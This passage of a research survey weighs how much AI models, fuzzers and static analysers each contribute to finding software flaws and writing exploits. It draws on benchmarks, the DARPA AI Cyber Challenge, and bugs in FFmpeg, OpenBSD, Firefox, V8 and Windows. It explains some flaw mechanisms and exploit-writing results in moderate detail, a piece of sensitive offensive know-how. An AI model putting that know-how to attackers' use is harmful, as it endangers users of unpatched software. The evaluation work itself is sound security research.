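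The general agents did far better than the static analysers, but part of the gap came from missing information. Fifty of the flaws were memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. CodeQL recognises the standard functions for reserving and releasing memory, but large projects often write their own. When the researchers gave the tools a list of each project's own functions, CodeQL found 28 of the 50 leaks, up from 3. Claude Code found 48, up from 40, so its lead fell from 37 leaks to 20.

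An expert who knows a project could write that list, so CodeQL's default result understates what an expert can do with the tool. For a beginner, the default result may be the right baseline. An agent that works out most of the list unaided then provides uplift by supplying expertise the beginner lacks, even if it analyses the code no better than CodeQL does.

A hundred of the 265 flaws were leaks of memory or other resources, which usually let an attacker do no more than exhaust a machine's resources. The agents also led on some more dangerous types. Codex found 10 of the 25 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, Claude Code found 9, and the static analysers found none. But Codex found only two of the 11 flaws that let an attacker inject system commands, the same number as SpotBugs.

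All 265 flaws were already public, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in training. Carlini and colleagues switched to looking for unknown flaws partly because it can be hard to tell whether a model found a known flaw or remembered it. Li and colleagues turned off internet search, which stops an agent from looking up the answer, but the model may still have learned it in training.

Their figures for false alarms have a different weakness, because they used Codex to judge whether each warning was real, including its own warnings. They checked 621 of these judgements by hand and agreed with about 94 per cent. For each tool on each project, they checked up to five warnings that Codex had judged real and up to five that it had judged false. Codex rarely reported more than five problems in a project, so they probably checked nearly all of its judgements of its own warnings.

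False alarms are a serious problem for beginners, who can't easily tell which warnings are real. CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about one kind of flaw in gpac, a multimedia program. Of these, 4,827 were about missing checks that the program didn't need because of how its developers use certain functions. Codex produced four warnings there, and all four were judged real. But Claude Code's warnings were wrong roughly three-quarters of the time or more, so not every agent has this advantage. Performance also depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 found 66 of the 110 C and C++ flaws when run in Codex but only 2 when run in RepoAudit, one of the specialised tools.

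### Flaws that coverage doesn't lead to

Tests on known flaws can't show whether AI finds flaws that years of fuzzing have missed. The clearest example of AI doing so is a flaw in FFmpeg that Carlini and colleagues found with Claude Mythos Preview. It concerns H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into one or more slices, each made up of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels.

FFmpeg keeps a table of each block's slice number. It first fills every entry with 65,535, the largest number an entry can hold, to mark "no slice yet". The slice counter can go much higher. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, so this causes no trouble. But if an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice is number 65,535, which is also the marker.

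When FFmpeg smooths the borders between blocks, it checks whether the neighbouring block is in the same slice. A block at the edge of the frame has no neighbour on one side, and the table entry there still holds the marker. In slice 65,535 the slice number equals the marker, so FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as real and writes outside the memory it should use.

Coverage does not steer a fuzzer towards a frame with the 65,536 slices needed for the crash. FFmpeg runs the same code for the five-thousandth slice as for the fifth, so adding slices soon stops producing new coverage. AFL also records how often each jump in the code happens, but only in broad ranges, and the highest range is 128 or more. It therefore doesn't register a frame with 60,000 slices as closer to a crash than one with 200. AFL's usual file limit of 1 megabyte would also leave only 16 bytes for each of the 65,536 slices.

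The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003, and a 2010 code change turned it into a vulnerability. Google's two-year fuzzing campaign on FFmpeg began after that change but missed the flaw, as did every later fuzzer and human reviewer. This is much stronger evidence than the SQLite case, where the flaw was new and the harnesses didn't reach it. The FFmpeg flaw isn't especially dangerous, though, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

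AI has found similar flaws in two web browsers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes one in Firefox that fuzzers had missed for years. An HTML table with more than 65,535 rows triggers the flaw by overflowing a 16-bit field.

Park and Yun found the other bug in Chrome's V8 engine using AFuzz, a system in which AI agents study an old bug and look for others with the same cause. One of V8's compilers stored a count in 16 bits. A single instruction could add at most 65,520, which still fits. The agents used two instructions that each added 33,000, and the total of 66,000 wrapped round to 464. Later stages of the compiler then relied on the wrong number and could access memory out of bounds.

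In each of these programs, the fault appears only after an ordinary step has happened tens of thousands of times, and fuzzers guided by code coverage don't favour inputs that merely repeat a step. Someone reading the code can see that the field holding the count is too small for the largest possible value. A fuzzer that made frames with 65,536 slices could find the FFmpeg flaw, but its designer would first have to suspect that the number mattered.

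The oldest flaw Mythos Preview found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding it took a different kind of reasoning. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps between them. OpenBSD crashed if one acknowledgement removed the only gap and added a new one. This seemed impossible, because the acknowledged range would have to start both at or before the beginning of the gap and after the highest byte acknowledged so far.

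OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, which gives the right answer only if they are less than 2³¹ apart. It also didn't check where an acknowledged range began. An attacker could therefore make both comparisons true by choosing a starting point about 2³¹ away from the real data. Anyone able to connect to the machine could use this to crash it repeatedly.

Carlini and colleagues give no fuzzing result for this part of OpenBSD, so the bug's age is mainly evidence that human reviewers missed it. They ran their scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times and found several dozen other problems, all less serious than this one.

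### Forty bugs in V8

V8 is a good place to test whether AI can improve on fuzzing because Google fuzzes it continuously with several tools. Park and Yun ran AFuzz on it for about a month in early 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released before Mythos Preview. They started from about 750 past security bugs and found 40 bugs, three of which other people or tools had already reported.

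The total includes errors with no clear security effect, such as departures from the JavaScript standard and miscalculations on uncommon processors. Six of the bugs occur only when an experimental feature is turned on. Google paid security bounties for four, which is a better guide than the total to how many were useful to an attacker.

Park and Yun also ran Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, for 72 hours. It found no bugs and reached about 18 per cent of V8's code. The AI ran for a month, so Google's continuous fuzzing is the better comparison. Google's fuzzers had missed most of the bugs AFuzz found, but they found one of the duplicates a day before Park and Yun reported it. The fuzzers gave no explanation of that bug, and a V8 developer thanked Park and Yun for providing one.

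Past bugs were an important part of AFuzz's method. In separate tests with about $1,000 of computing each, it found 3, 2 and 4 bugs at three levels of effort when it started from past bugs, and 1, 1 and 0 when it didn't. Fuzzers had found some of those past bugs, so the AI's results partly depended on fuzzing. But the AI could use an old bug in a way that a fuzzer can't. The bug that led to the 66,000 flaw was in a different compiler, and triggering it took a JavaScript function with about 65,000 variables. The code that triggered the new flaw was in another language, WebAssembly, so no series of small changes to the JavaScript function would have produced it.

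### What Firefox's numbers count

Mozilla's figures for April 2026 are the best public count of how many security bugs each method found in one program. Firefox releases that month fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

| How the bugs were found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
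| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The three figures of about 37 come from Mozilla's statement that the remaining 111 bugs split roughly into thirds. Fuzzing and similar techniques thus accounted for about 9 per cent of the fixes. Their share was small because the AI finds increased the total. The techniques still worked, since 37 is more than the usual monthly total for all methods in 2025.

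Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, based on the kind of crash. It generally doesn't build exploits to check, and an attacker usually needs several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox. Some of the flaws help only an attacker who has already taken control of the restricted process that displays web pages and wants to break out of it. Mozilla says such flaws are very hard to reach with fuzzers and that AI covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

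These counts record which method got credit, so they don't show how many of the 271 a fuzzer would eventually have found. Mozilla also doesn't report how much computing or staff time each method received. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and engineers built the AI system on top of their existing fuzzing infrastructure.

The timing of the comparison also favours AI. A new method can find flaws that have built up for years, and some of these were 15 or 20 years old. Fuzzers had long since found the flaws they could easily reach in the same code. OSS-Fuzz also found a large number of flaws early on when it started testing ImageMagick. April's total is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws AI will find each month once the backlog has gone.

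### Better than fuzzers, or better than earlier AI?

Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox and FFmpeg that fuzzers had missed. That doesn't show that it was much better than earlier AI models, and the comparison with earlier models is the relevant one for deciding whether to release a new model.

The developers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had used fuzzers and static analysers on it for years. Over the 8 to 10 months before May 2026, they also scanned it with AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI. The AI scans led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, and probably a dozen or more of the bugs were confirmed vulnerabilities.

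*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post on daniel.haxx.se by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes what happened when someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 lesser bugs, with few false alarms.

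Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing" and saw no sign that the model was much better than earlier AI tools. But he also wrote that AI tools in general were significantly better than any traditional code analyser at finding security flaws. So for curl, most of the gain over traditional analysers came from AI tools that predated Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations and found 142 per cent more in April 2026 than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI therefore thought it unclear how much better Mythos Preview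 was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It saw clearer improvements in avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious, both of which save people time.

It also cites AISLE's claim that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a known flaw is easier than searching a whole program for it.

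One of Anthropic's tests partly controls for effort. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview produced 595. That suggests a little over twice as many crashes for the same number of attempts, though each attempt may cost more with the newer model. The improvement in exploitation was larger. The test had no fuzzer for comparison, and its crash counts don't show how many new vulnerabilities the models found.

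Later events also weaken the inference that earlier tools had left little to find in curl. daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) reports that by late May the project was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025, and had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner service reported a flaw that could in principle let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst in a long time, although he thought a successful attack unlikely because it required so many conditions.

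Either the scans in the spring missed that flaw or developers introduced it afterwards. A single scan can easily miss a flaw. When Park and Yun repeated their search for 21 bugs that AFuzz had already found, using the same starting points, their most successful set-up found the bug again in only 32 of 105 attempts.

A further batch from OSS Scanner in November shows how much vulnerability totals depend on who counts them. daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the batch listed 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They dismissed three as not bugs and rejected one whose suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. The project had by then raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the maintainers would probably have accepted somewhat more of the batch in the spring. Forty-one of the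 45 reports identified real problems in code that people had fuzzed for years, but few of those problems would have helped an attacker.

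## How much of a combined system's success comes from AI

Most of the strongest bug-finding systems, including Mozilla's, use both fuzzers and language models. When such a system finds a flaw, tools that attackers already had may be partly responsible.

The best evidence on how much AI contributes to a combined system's success comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 as a successor to its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Teams built systems that find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

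Zhang and colleagues, who include some of the finalists and organisers, studied the systems' code and results. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs, across the final's 48 scored projects. Some papers, such as *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), count 53 projects because they include five that had no fuzzing harness and earned no points. The organisers wrote most of the flaws specially so that models couldn't have memorised them in training.

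The final scores are a poor measure of what AI contributed. A patch earned up to six points, while finding a flaw earned up to two. The scores also depended heavily on reliability. The winning system, ATLANTIS, scored nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, but the second- and third-placed systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one very large project filled their disks.

### Two routes to a proof

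To earn points for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program fail. The teams produced these inputs in two ways.

On the fuzzing route, six of the seven systems used a model to write small Python programs that generated seed inputs for the fuzzer, often after the model read the harness to determine the expected format. Four of them also used a model to write inputs meant to get the fuzzer past a check where it was stuck.

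On the direct route, a model picks out suspicious code and writes an input meant to trigger the flaw. This usually takes several attempts. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Java part of the winning system scores each attempt by how far it gets along the path to the suspicious code. If the path has four locations, an input that reaches the second scores 0.4, one that reaches the last without triggering the flaw scores 0.8, and one that triggers it scores 1. The model then gets feedback on where its input went wrong and tries again.

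Five teams passed the model's inputs to their fuzzers, including the ones that failed, because an input that almost works may need only a small random change. Three teams also gave the model information from fuzzing, such as which code the fuzzer had reached.

Two teams, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, produced proofs only by fuzzing, though both gave their fuzzers some seeds written by a model. Lacrosse's system crashed early. Of the 70 flaws in Kim and colleagues' count, 42-b3yond-6ug found 41 and spent $1,100 on language models, while ATLANTIS found 43 and spent $29,400.

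That is imperfect evidence that heavy use of models is poor value, because ATLANTIS used part of its model budget to write patches, which earned it most of its lead. It also failed to work on any of the challenges from one Java project, which contained seven planted flaws.

### What the winner's percentages count

ATLANTIS recorded which component produced each input that passed the contest's automatic checks. The first six rows of this table list components of one large module. The separate C and Java modules each combined fuzzers with language models.

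| Component | Use of language models | Accepted inputs | Share of all 118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuzzer | None | 58 | 49.2% |
| Sample inputs supplied with the projects | None | 9 | 7.6% |
| Fuzzing with symbolic execution | During development only | 2 | 1.7% |
| Dictionaries of useful values | Low | 0 | 0% |
| Descriptions of the input format | Medium | 8 | 6.8% |
| Agents that look for flaws and write inputs | High | 7 | 5.9% |
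| Separate C module | Mixed | 18 | 15.3% |
| Separate Java module | Mixed | 15 | 12.7% |
| Unknown | – | 1 | 0.8% |

The ordinary fuzzer seems to have produced half the inputs, and the two components that relied most on models only about 13 per cent. But the table doesn't show how many of the 33 inputs from the C and Java modules were written by models. If all of them were, the models' share would rise to 41 per cent. The fuzzer's share also rises, to 69 per cent, if only the 84 inputs from its own module are counted.

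More importantly, these are shares of inputs, not flaws. ATLANTIS had 118 accepted inputs but found only 43 flaws, so it often submitted several inputs for the same flaw. Twenty-five of the inputs were for libexif, a small image metadata library in which the organisers had planted two flaws. A fuzzer that triggers one flaw in ten slightly different ways can get ten times the credit of a model that triggers a harder flaw once. The server logs behind the table are also incomplete.

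Kim and colleagues warn that the figures credit only the component that produced the final input. The components shared a pool of inputs, so a model could write a seed that passed a difficult check, and the fuzzer could then turn it into a crash and get all the credit. The team saw components help one another in this way throughout the contest and its own tests.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the opposite split for FuzzingBrain, which came fourth. In three practice rounds before the final, the system's models found nearly all the proofs and its fuzzer found only one or two. FuzzingBrain used ten model-based strategies for finding flaws, alongside a single fuzzer, libFuzzer, with a deliberately minimal set-up. It produced most of its proofs and patches within 30 minutes, which left the fuzzer little time to find the proofs first. The share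 of success credited to AI therefore depends partly on how much effort a team put into the rest of its system.

### What fuzzing could have found alone

Zhang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by testing each planted flaw separately. They ran the ordinary fuzzer from ATLANTIS without any help from a model, giving it 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each harness that could reach a planted flaw. They repeated the test three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

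| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by ordinary fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing alone could find 54 per cent of the flaws, and the seven teams together added another 35 per cent. Fuzzing did much worse on Java than on C. Java programs often expect inputs with a complicated structure, such as XML, and their supplied seed inputs were worse. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly.

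Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 extra flaws to language models, because models were the teams' most common addition to basic fuzzing. Some of the flaws were in code that the program reached after decompressing or decoding its input. A model can read the decoding code and write an input that decodes correctly, while a fuzzer's random changes usually ruin the encoding.

Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges where the system received a recent code change and had to find the flaw it introduced. Big Sleep used the same kind of hint on SQLite. Two teams also had directed fuzzers, which steer towards chosen parts of a program without a model. Neither found a flaw in these challenges that the other teams had missed, which supports crediting the models.

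The test has biases in both directions. The fuzzer had an advantage because it was given the right harness, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance. The organisers had also made many of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test patching. But the fuzzer might have found more with a longer run or better seeds. Fuzzing's 54 per cent probably wouldn't hold for heavily fuzzed programs, which have fewer easy flaws left.

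### Later attempts on the same flaws

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a rebuilt version of FuzzingBrain and Claude Code on the 40 C flaws. The table also includes Zhang and colleagues' result for ordinary fuzzing on the same flaws.

| System | Flaws found, of 40 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 | Right harness supplied |
| Ordinary fuzzing | 30 | Right harness supplied, best of three runs |
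| ATLANTIS | 29 | The contest |
| Claude Code | 26 | Right harness supplied, up to two hours of human guidance |
| First FuzzingBrain | 14 | The contest |

Newer models probably explain part of FuzzingBrain V2's lead over the contest systems. It used Claude models from late 2025, which Anthropic released after the contest final. One of the flaws it found appears only when a program reads a time with a seconds value of 60, as happens when timekeepers add a leap second. The program rejects most such times unless they match a real leap second. The model inferred this from feedback on its failed inputs, then tried the dates of historical leap seconds, which a fuzzer doesn't have, until one worked.

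Finding 26 flaws is also impressive for a general agent like Claude Code, since dozens of specialists spent two years on ATLANTIS. But Claude Code relied on human guidance and still found fewer flaws than a fuzzer with no AI. FuzzingBrain V2 used the same generation of models and found ten more flaws than Claude Code, which suggests that its fuzzers and analysis tools also helped, though it had up to four hours for some flaws.

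Much of the rest may come from hindsight, because FuzzingBrain V2 and Claude Code were each given the right harness and the right sanitizer, the tool that detects the error. In the contest, a system had to divide its budget among every combination of harness and sanitizer, and one project, the network analyser Wireshark, has 47 harnesses. The first FuzzingBrain used up its OpenAI credits in one practice round, largely on harnesses that couldn't reach the flaw. FuzzingBrain V2's $1,786 bill for all 40 flaws doesn't include that kind of waste.

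Its designers had also competed on these flaws before and could learn from what went wrong. Their first system submitted nothing after the fourth day of the final, so part of the rise from 14 to 36 came from the new system continuing to work. To isolate the effect of the models, someone would have to run the old system with new models or the new system with old ones.

### Removing one part at a time

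An ablation measures what a part contributes by removing it and running the system again. Sheng and colleagues did this with five parts of FuzzingBrain V2, which found 36 flaws with all its parts in place.

| Part removed | Flaws found without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Background fuzzer | 35 | 1 |
| Agent that checks suspected flaws | 30 | 6 |
| Agent that divides the code by function | 29 | 7 |
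| Tools that show what happens as the program runs | 28 | 8 |
| Targeted fuzzer | 19 | 17 |

The background fuzzer explores the program widely, while the targeted fuzzer runs the inputs that the model writes for one suspected flaw and alters those that fail. The paper lists 21 of the 36 flaws, or 58 per cent, as found by the background fuzzer, but without it the system found only one fewer. The background fuzzer mainly made the system faster, since the other parts found nearly all the same flaws but took longer. Without it, the average successful search took 24 minutes instead of 12 for code changes and 31 minutes instead of 18 for whole programs.

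Giving AI a percentage of the credit for a combined system's success is misleading when the system's parts can find the same flaws. Suppose a fuzzer alone would find 30 flaws and a model alone would also find 30, with 25 in common, so that together they find 35. If credit goes to whichever finds a flaw first, the fuzzer gets credit for 30 flaws when it always reaches the common ones first, but only 5 when the model does. Removing either one would lose 5 flaws, regardless of which reaches the common ones first.

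Ablation has the opposite problem when parts depend on each other, because it can count the same flaw more than once. If finding a flaw takes both a seed from the model and a random change from the fuzzer, removing either part loses the flaw, so both get full credit for it. The five losses in the table add up to 39, which is more flaws than the system found.

Shapley values, which Murray and colleagues used to divide uplift among its causes, would credit the fuzzer and the model with 17.5 each of the 35 flaws in the invented example. That may be a fair way to share credit, but it overstates the uplift for an attacker who already has the fuzzer. That attacker gains only the 5 flaws that the fuzzer would not find alone.

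Measuring what AI adds to existing tools means removing every use of a language model and keeping the fuzzers. Sheng and colleagues' ablations don't do this, because the background fuzzer uses seeds written by a model. Even the version that found 19 flaws relied on AI.

Zhang and colleagues' test of ordinary fuzzing comes closest to measuring AI's contribution, but it compares a fuzzer in ideal conditions with complete systems in a contest. This difference in conditions is how ordinary fuzzing could find 30 of the C flaws when the complete ATLANTIS system found 29. Zhang and colleagues ran no ablation of the finalists' systems, because moving seven large and very different systems onto one platform would take too much engineering and the models are expensive to run. A later project, OSS-CRS, has begun to bring the teams' techniques together so that researchers can compare them under the same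 conditions.

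## Turning a vulnerability into a working attack

Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge could score points with an input that made a program fail. An attacker usually needs more, because most attacks depend on making the program run the attacker's code or leak data.

### From a crash to control

A fuzzer can rely on random changes to a program's input because almost any failure counts as a success, but an exploit has to make the program fail in one particular way. To exploit a memory flaw, an attacker may first have to find where the program keeps its data, then change one chosen value and use that change to control what the program does next. Each step depends on the previous one, and random changes almost never complete them all.

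Modern software also has protections that make flaws harder to exploit. For example, an operating system can load a program at a different, unpredictable address each time, and a browser runs code from web pages in a sandbox, which limits the code's access to the rest of the computer. An attacker may therefore have to combine several flaws, whereas a fuzzer only has to find one. Other flaws take hardly any skill to exploit. To exploit the phf flaw of 1996, an attacker needed only a specially written web address. How much work AI can save an attacker therefore depends heavily on the kind of flaw.

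Before AI could write exploits, an attacker who wanted to use a known flaw would start by looking for a published exploit. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company VulnCheck collected more than 20,000 public exploits and analyses of flaws in 2025. Fake exploits written by AI are now common for well-known flaws, and the team most often rejects a page on the code-sharing site GitHub because it contains no exploit code. A beginner could waste a lot of time on these fakes and empty pages. The EPSS study found that framework modules cover far fewer flaws than published exploit code does.

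Researchers had also built programs that write exploits, in a field called automatic exploit generation. Many of these programs extend symbolic execution. They take the conditions an input must meet to reach a flaw, add the condition that the attacker's data must decide what runs next, and use a solver to look for an input that meets them all. The systems in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge wrote exploits, but only for the contest's simplified software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the older methods as needing expert knowledge, source code and days of computing. This slightly overstates the requirements, since the contest's systems worked without source code. But the field never produced a tool that a criminal could download and use against a modern browser. If nobody had published an exploit, the attacker generally had to write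 one by hand or buy one.

### GPT-4 against ZAP and Metasploit

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI agent with existing tools. The test used 15 publicly known flaws in open-source software, most of them in web applications, and the agent had five attempts at each. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 13 of them (87 per cent), and about 40 per cent of its individual attempts worked. With nine other language models, it exploited none. The paper reports the same result for two free tools, Metasploit and ZAP (a scanner that probes websites for common weaknesses).

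The agent had much more information to work with than the tools did. It received the official description of each flaw and could use a browser, a terminal and web search. ZAP can't use a written description, and Metasploit can exploit only flaws for which it has a module. Fang and colleagues also write that they couldn't run the tools on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. The tools' score of 0 per cent therefore includes flaws on which nobody tested them. The paper describes both tools as scanners that can't exploit a flaw on their own, although exploiting flaws is Metasploit's main purpose.

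Metasploit did have a module for at least one of the 15 flaws. It exploits a flaw in runc, a program that runs other software in isolated containers. Rapid7's *runc (docker) File Descriptor Leak Privilege Escalation* (2024) dates the module to 5 February 2024, five days after the flaw became public and about two months before Fang and colleagues' paper. Someone who selected that module might have raised Metasploit's score to 1 out of 15.

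Published exploits were even easier to find. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found them for 11 of the flaws, all linked from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Most were only a few lines long, and the agent could have found them with its web search. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, without search, it failed, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits included.

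Fang and colleagues point out that 11 of the 15 flaws (not necessarily the same 11) became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of those 11. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have learned the exploits in training, but the agent could still have looked them up. Rohlf couldn't show that it did, because Fang and colleagues hadn't released their prompts, code or transcripts.

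Copying public exploits can't explain every success, though. Rohlf found no public exploit for four of the 15 flaws, and GPT-4 failed on only two of the 15, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. One of the four was an attack on online shops that came from a 2017 academic paper.

A better baseline would be a person who reads the database entry and follows the link. That person might have exploited up to 11 of the 15 flaws, or 73 per cent, without any AI. GPT-4's advantage could then be as little as 13 percentage points instead of 87. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was good at combining existing material, and warned that people should "not confuse things AI can do with things we can only do with AI". But some would-be attackers can't adapt and run a published exploit, and an agent that does it for them gives them real uplift. Fang and colleagues didn't test any people, so their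 results can't show how large that uplift is.

Testing GPT-4 without the descriptions is closer to a fair comparison with ZAP. In that test, its success rate fell to 7 per cent, or 1 flaw out of 15. The agent identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them.

Fang and colleagues also estimated that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with GPT-4 and $25 with a security expert, assuming the expert took half an hour. An expert who copied a published exploit might need only a few minutes.

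Other researchers still repeat the 0 per cent figure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* gives it without mentioning that the tools couldn't run on some of the flaws, and calls these free tools "commercial vulnerability scanners". Schneier, in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, quotes the abstract of a follow-up paper in which teams of agents exploited flaws that nobody had described to them. The follow-up paper calls these flaws zero-days because the agents didn't know about them, a looser use of the term than usual.

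### Writing exploits that nobody had published

An AI model can't copy an exploit if none exists for the flaw. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a test using a zero-day that an AI agent had found in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Agents built on two models from late 2025, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to exploit the flaw in six scenarios with different protections and goals. They wrote more than 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

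Most of the tasks took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or $150 including the other runs Heelan started in parallel. QuickJS is a much easier target than a browser, with roughly a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. The agents also relied on known gaps in the protections and didn't discover new ways to defeat them, but Heelan notes that human exploit writers usually do the same.

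Heelan thinks exploit writing suits AI agents because the results are easy to check. An exploit gives the attacker an ability that the program shouldn't allow, such as starting another program, and a short script can test for that ability. An agent can therefore keep trying without human help, and the main limit is how much computing its owner can afford. It can also work on its own copy of the software. An intruder in a live network has to be more careful, because one mistake can alert the defenders and end the attack. Heelan therefore considers the experiments weaker evidence about what AI can do after a break-in.

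Carlini and colleagues tried a harder target, the JavaScript engine in Firefox 147. They started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in it, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The 181 successes may include many exploits for the same flaw. They also ran the test without the browser's sandbox and some other defences, which made it easier than attacking a real user's browser.

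The same team's test on OSS-Fuzz projects requires models to find a flaw as well as exploit it. It grades the worst crash a model achieves at each entry point on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

| Worst result, from about 7,000 entry points | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | 595 |
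| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5, complete control | 0 | 10 |

Only Mythos Preview reached the top tier, but it did so in just ten of about 7,000 runs, or roughly 0.14 per cent. Each success was in a different, fully patched program, so an attacker could have had ten new ways to break in.

### From a patch to an exploit

A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can turn patches into working attacks. For 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the models were given the code changes that fixed each flaw. For 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, they were given the program files from before and after the patch, along with code reconstructed by Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering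 tool. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up published exploits.

| | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 came fairly close to Mythos Preview at triggering the flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in model usage fees. The Windows test involved Ghidra, a free tool that an attacker without AI could also use. The test therefore shows what a model can do with Ghidra, but not how much the model adds to what an attacker could do with Ghidra alone.

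Xiao and colleagues take their only non-AI baseline from past attacks. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit, whereas Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. But the month may include time when nobody was working on an exploit. Another of their examples is WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. WannaCry used an exploit that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published four weeks before the attack, so the 59 days are a poor measure of how long the exploit took to write.

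Microsoft's forecasts provide another rough comparison. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and fully exploited one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues think Microsoft bases these ratings on what human researchers can do.

Anthropic's researchers conclude that one person with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they built the test system themselves and no beginner took part. Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* reports that companies with early access to Mythos Preview and a similar OpenAI model saw gains in speed, scale and exploit writing, but still depended on experienced operators.

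### Seven months ahead of what?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index and fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached a score that this trend predicted for about seven months later, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

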